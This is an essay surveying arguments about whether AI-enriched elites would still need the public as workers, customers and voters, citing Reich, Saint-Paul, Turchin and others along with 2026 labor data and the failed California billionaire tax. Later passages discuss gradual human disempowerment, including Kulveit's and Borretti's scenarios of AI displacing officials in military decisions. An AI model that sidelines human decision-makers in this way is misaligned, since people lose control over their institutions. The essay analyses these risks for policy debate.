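Reich's 1991 remedy of schooling and training loses its economic case if AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people, because training can't win people jobs that machines do better for less. The case could weaken well before then. Carvalho describes a student who sees AI outperform most programmers and decides not to learn programming. Employers then find fewer good programmers and use more AI, which discourages the next class of students. Education would still help people govern themselves and enjoy their lives, but the elite would have to value those benefits for other people's sake. Drago and Laine write that parents may still want human teachers, but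 nobody powerful will have an incentive to fund the schools.

Carvalho would rather limit the elite's power than make workers more useful. He wants competition authorities to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, which was to stop private companies from gaining the power of kings. He also wants them to measure who controls the whole economy, as well as who dominates each market. For example, a person might own 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company might own 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those might own 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The person would control companies worth $300 billion but be entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits.

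He also proposes filling some seats in legislatures by lot, as ancient Athens did with its councils, because an elite cannot choose or finance members selected at random. It could still try to bribe them afterward. He thinks democracies outside the United States should build their own AI systems, so that they can tax them and don't have to depend on American companies. Carvalho thinks slowing AI down would be unwise and nearly impossible, and he wants these measures in place before people know whether they will be among the winners.

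Drago and Laine sum up their program as avert, diffuse and democratize. They would avert disasters with defensive technology, such as tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA and repair insecure software, because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to put AI under central control. They would spread AI widely, at first as tools that make people more productive and later as systems that people own and that act for them. They would also bring institutions closer to the public while the public still has bargaining power.

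In the invented example, tools that assist workers would keep the gain from skilled workers above zero for longer. Drago and Laine accept that this can't last if AI keeps improving, which is why their plan moves from work to ownership. But owning an AI system won't give a poor family much leverage if a rich family can run a million copies, so the plan also depends on how widely people own the computers, energy and land that AI needs.

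Kulveit and colleagues are the least confident. They call for ways to measure how much influence people are losing, efforts to protect that influence, and research on how economies, cultures and states affect one another. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between institutions. They also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

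## Would AI-enriched elites still need the public?

At the end of 2026, AI-enriched elites still need the public. Their companies run on other people's work, and voters can still tax what they own. Labor-replacing AI would make that work unnecessary, so the rich would need another reason to care how everyone else is doing. Reich now hopes they will realize that they need customers. But they need customers less than it seems, and less than they need governments to protect their property.

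### Workers

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country, in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A second official measure, which covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

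AI cannot explain the early part of this fall, which began in 2001 according to Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, whose speech appears in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share also measures dependence poorly, because if every employee stayed home tomorrow, companies would lose nearly all of their output, not just half. Workers can lose bargaining power and still be indispensable, and Turchin cites research that attributes much of the stagnation in ordinary pay since the 1970s to weaker unions and labor standards.

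The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to research that Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from hires that companies never made, which fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms would stop recruiting juniors before they laid anyone off. But the researchers treat AI only as a possible cause, and the size of the gap depends on how long the old trend would have continued.

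The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited it with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). A survey like this cannot count jobs that never existed. The Economist estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, compared with 200,000 layoffs that companies attributed to it, according to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026).

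Forecasts disagree about who will lose. The headline figure in Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) comes from three scenarios for the American job market published by the AI company Anthropic. The consultancy McKinsey expects more new jobs than automated ones over the next decade. Its report *Workforce in motion* (2026), by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, estimates that 11 million people may have to change occupation, most of them in lower-paid office, shop and transport work. In that forecast, many symbolic analysts do well again. Even if one in five white-collar jobs disappeared, employers would still need people to do the rest.

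### Customers

Investors and companies made about $3.2 trillion worth of AI deals in the first half of 2026. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), Reich argued that AI would destroy millions of jobs and leave most people unable to afford what it produced. He dismissed the promise of shorter working weeks because he expected companies that cut the week to four days to pay for only four. He concluded that AI's leaders might support sharing the gains once they saw how much they needed "a consuming public."

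In 1991 Reich had argued almost the reverse, reasoning that customers abroad could replace poorer ones at home. If AI cut wages everywhere, companies would have no richer market to turn to.

The economist Gilles Saint-Paul models this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025). In his model, people buy one of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method, whose cost sets the price. For each good, one "oligarch" owns a cheaper modern method. This method needs a fixed staff of skilled workers, so it is profitable only if enough people can afford the good.

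AI then replaces the skilled staff with software. Each oligarch's costs fall, but skilled workers lose their extra pay and earn the same wage as unskilled workers. Oligarchs whose goods are too expensive for people on that wage lose their market. Saint-Paul assumes that oligarchs control policy, so the public gets only the policies that some oligarchs find profitable. They can tax profits to fund a basic income, or restrict AI to preserve skilled jobs, an option he calls post-Fordism and compares to Henry Ford's decision to pay higher wages.

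Once companies use AI, the number of goods each person buys is

n = w / (p − t(p − c))

where w is the unskilled wage, p the price of each good, c the cost of making it and t the tax rate on profits. Suppose the wage is 60, and each good sells for 3 and costs 1 to make. Bread is the 10th good in the order and a dishwasher the 25th. The last three columns show profit after tax for each member of the public.

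| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each person buys | Bread maker's profit | Dishwasher maker's profit | All oligarchs' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 20 | 2.00 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 percent | 15 | 25 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 35 |
| 50 percent | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 |

The dishwasher maker wants a 30 percent tax, because at a lower rate nobody can afford a dishwasher, and at a higher rate he pays more tax without gaining customers. The bread maker wants no tax, because people buy bread anyway. Oligarchs as a group lose money with every tax increase, because the money they pay in tax comes back to them minus the cost of making the extra goods.

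The result therefore depends on who decides. A single oligarch with the final say will usually allow AI and set a basic income just high enough for people to buy his product. If the government can't collect that much tax, he may prefer to restrict AI. But if oligarchs compete by offering money to politicians, the policy with the highest total profit wins. When they can also bid over the tax rate, makers of necessities outbid the others and get AI with no basic income. If they expect public pressure to force high taxes after AI arrives, they pay to block AI instead. Owners of threatened companies would fight harder against AI if they valued staying in business for its own sake.

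Saint-Paul's model gives Reich only limited support. Some owners have a reason to keep the public solvent, but owners as a whole do not, and the ones who do may lose. The model also leaves workers better off than labor-replacing AI would, because they still earn an unskilled wage. If that wage were zero, the formula would give zero sales at any tax rate, because the basic income comes from taxing profits on sales to the public, and people with no money could not make the first purchase. A government could tax land or machines instead, but owners would then be funding the public's purchases from them.

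The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thinks technology billionaires envision AI agents replacing people as customers. In *When AIs become consumers* (2025), he describes agents that earn cryptocurrency for their work and spend it on the energy, memory and processing power they need to do more. Companies would compete for the business of trillions of agents instead of billions of people. He names no billionaire who has proposed this, and doubts that current technology will lead to much more than a market crash.

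An AI agent that buys computing power does so for whoever hired it, and that could be a rich person who wants a longer life or a government that wants missiles. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, describes a state whose weapons orders keep factories, smelters and mines busy, all staffed by AIs. Owners supplied by their own robots would not need to sell anything.

Rushkoff sees some good in this. If owners no longer wanted people as workers or buyers, he argues, people could go back to making and trading things locally and treat food and housing as shared resources. The public would in effect secede from the rich. But it would still need land and energy, which the rich might own.

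For now, AI companies also need other people's savings. Herbst (2026) reports in *Fourteen to One* that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record. A company with large enough profits could pay for its own expansion instead.

### Can the rich leave?

Some technology investors have tried to do without their governments. In a 2013 talk about Silicon Valley's "ultimate exit" from the United States, Balaji Srinivasan compared the country to Microsoft, an aging giant. His 2022 book *The Network State* proposed that online communities buy land in scattered places and eventually win diplomatic recognition. No established country has recognized one. In 2024, Srinivasan opened a school for the movement in Malaysia, with roughly 150 people in its first group.

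Próspera, a private city on the Honduran island of Roatán, got further. Its backers include funds tied to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, and a 2013 law let it write many of its own rules. It attracted a couple of thousand residents at most, many of whom had only registered online and lived elsewhere. Honduras repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company took the country to an international tribunal and claimed nearly $11 billion, so people who wanted to escape government still relied on a body created by governments to enforce a government's promise.

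Smaller projects met the same obstacle. In 2019 the Thai navy removed a floating cabin off Phuket where a couple had been living. California Forever, a company backed by several technology billionaires, bought more than 60,000 acres northeast of San Francisco for a new city, then withdrew a 2024 county ballot measure that would have allowed it.

Bunkers are more common but harder to count. Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn, guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of refuge. Thiel became a New Zealand citizen, but in 2022 a local council refused him permission to build a lodge there. In a 2018 essay, Rushkoff recalled five wealthy men asking him how to keep their guards loyal once money was worthless. They had considered putting locks on the food supply that only they could open, or using robots as guards. Robots might solve the loyalty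 problem, but they would not make a government give up its territory.

Many investors have since moved closer to the state. The historian Quinn Slobodian wrote in Project Syndicate in 2024 that technology leaders who once advocated leaving the state behind were queuing to "attach themselves, remora-like, to the federal government." (A remora is a fish that clings to sharks.) He wrote that their objections to the state disappear once it becomes a major client.

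Reich makes a harsher version of this charge in The New Daily's *Voters of all political persuasions loath 'Big Tech' billionaires* (2026). He says that three billionaires gave more than $600 million to Republican candidates in the 2026 midterms, and that the Trump administration gave technology companies contracts, tariff exemptions and light regulation in return for their leaders' support. His examples show that there were both gifts and benefits, but they do not prove that the gifts bought the benefits.

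When elites influence a government, the result for everyone else can be the same as if they had seceded. The symbolic analysts Reich described in 1991 withdrew their support from public services without leaving the country. A company that sells software to the army needs a government that can pay its bills, but it may lobby for military spending while opposing taxes for schools. It has a stake in the public's prosperity only as long as the government's money comes mainly from the public.

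### Voters

The owners of AI companies have become rich quickly enough to attract attention. According to a chart that Herbst reproduces, Anthropic's 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion at the end of its first day of trading, slightly more than the combined wealth of the poorest 45 million American households. Reich expects a political reaction. In a September column on "AI populism," Reich (2026) described a Washington conference where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both attacked AI companies. He also cited polls in which about 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers.

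Democrats won control of Congress that November. *The Anti-Billionaire Midterms* (Blanc, 2026) found that 25 of their 32 Senate campaign websites mentioned billionaires before the vote, up from 6 of 32 in 2024. The count shows what candidates thought would help them but does not measure anger about AI in particular. The centrist group Third Way credited the victory to moderates.

A more direct test came in California, where Reich had helped a health workers' union launch a tax on billionaires, as he wrote in *A Wealth Tax that Will Work* (2025). The measure became Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on fortunes above $1 billion, mostly to replace federal money for health care. Voters rejected it. Its opponents raised about ten times as much as its supporters, and the Google cofounder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure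 to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Brin and his cofounder Larry Page had also begun cutting their ties with the state.

The tax failed for reasons besides money. Governor Gavin Newsom and Planned Parenthood also opposed it, and California's budget relies heavily on income tax from the people who might leave. At the same election, voters approved a separate tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). An income tax reaches Reich's symbolic analysts, such as well-paid engineers, every year. The rejected tax was aimed at AI-enriched elites, who owe no income tax on the rising value of their shares until they sell them.

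In *Office Hours* (2026), Reich lists several ways to share AI's gains: charity from the new billionaires, a basic income, a national fund that owns part of the AI companies, and Social Security at age 50. He gives objections to each, such as that donors may prefer to fund new museum wings and that early retirement favors the well-paid because they live longer. His July column doesn't mention charity and adds wealth taxes to pay for child care, elder care and health care.

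He also suggests there that a public fund could own half of all AI shares. Sanders argues for much the same in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and on June 18 he introduced a bill to create such a fund, according to the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. The fund would pay little at first. Reich expected Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX to be worth more than $1 trillion each. As a rough calculation, a fund that owned half of $3 trillion in shares and paid out 4 percent a year would give each American about $175. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so replacing even a tenth of their pay would take twenty times as much. The shares would be worth far more if AI took over that much work, but the economist Dean Baker doubts that it will. He thinks AI companies are probably in a bubble and that a fund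 could give their owners more public money, so he would rather raise the ordinary corporate income tax.

Reich complained in July that the leaders of AI companies had offered no answer to lost incomes, which was unfair to some of them. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labor in April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, favored giving everyone access to computing power, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Such offers suggest that these leaders still think public opinion matters, although proposing a tax is much easier than paying one. By October, in *The Wealthy Hold More Power Than Ever* (2026), Reich was asking how a government could pass reforms to restrain the people who controlled it.

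### Lawyers with nothing to lose

If voting doesn't make elites share, fear of revolt still might. Turchin uses horses to show why power matters. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as cars and tractors took over their work, and society hardly noticed because horses cannot organize. Men without college degrees have fared better, but they have had few leaders of their own.

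Turchin worries most about lawyers among the professionals who might lead a revolution if AI took their jobs. Lawyers have led a disproportionate share of past revolutions, and Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates start at around $190,000 a year and about half at around $60,000, often with $160,000 of debt. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. He says past societies with too many frustrated professionals usually went through a revolution or a civil war.

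Turchin concedes that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages is now falling, but he does not think age is the main cause of unrest. Individual responses to AI have been quieter so far. A Guardian report, summarized by SmarterArticles, found professionals leaving their careers early because they expected AI to ruin those careers. One started a degree in comparative literature, another became a barista, and a software engineer joined the police. A few interviews are weak evidence, and these people left by choice, whereas Turchin's argument is about people with large debts and nowhere to go.

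### Owners could lose control too

Owners might not remain powerful enough to withdraw. Borretti imagines a society with AI doing all the work at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of owners in between. These owners do not manage, invent or fight. They hold legal claims to the profits, which have value only while the state honors them. In a serious war, the government could seize the factories and the machines would keep working.

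Seizing property today damages a country's economy, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose what they make. Borretti argues that obedient AI would remove this deterrent, since it would be equally productive for any owner. Shares in an AI company, land or a bunker would then give their owners little protection.

Officials would be next. People need sleep and take hours to understand what a machine can process immediately, so a country that let AI make its military decisions would beat one that waited for its generals. Over time, leaders would merely approve choices that AI had prepared. Borretti reaches much the same conclusion as *Gradual Disempowerment*, but his argument relies more on war between states than on competition between companies. He thinks people would be at the machines' mercy even if the machines treated them well.

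His argument depends on AI being able to do everything, and he admits people might keep some useful role. It also depends on the rich having little political power of their own. Brin and his allies put their money into a campaign to win votes on Proposition 40, so their apparent power depended on voters. A government that no longer needed voters would have much less reason to fear such a campaign. Owners therefore have a selfish reason to want a public strong enough to restrain the state, though each might find it easier to seek the state's favor.
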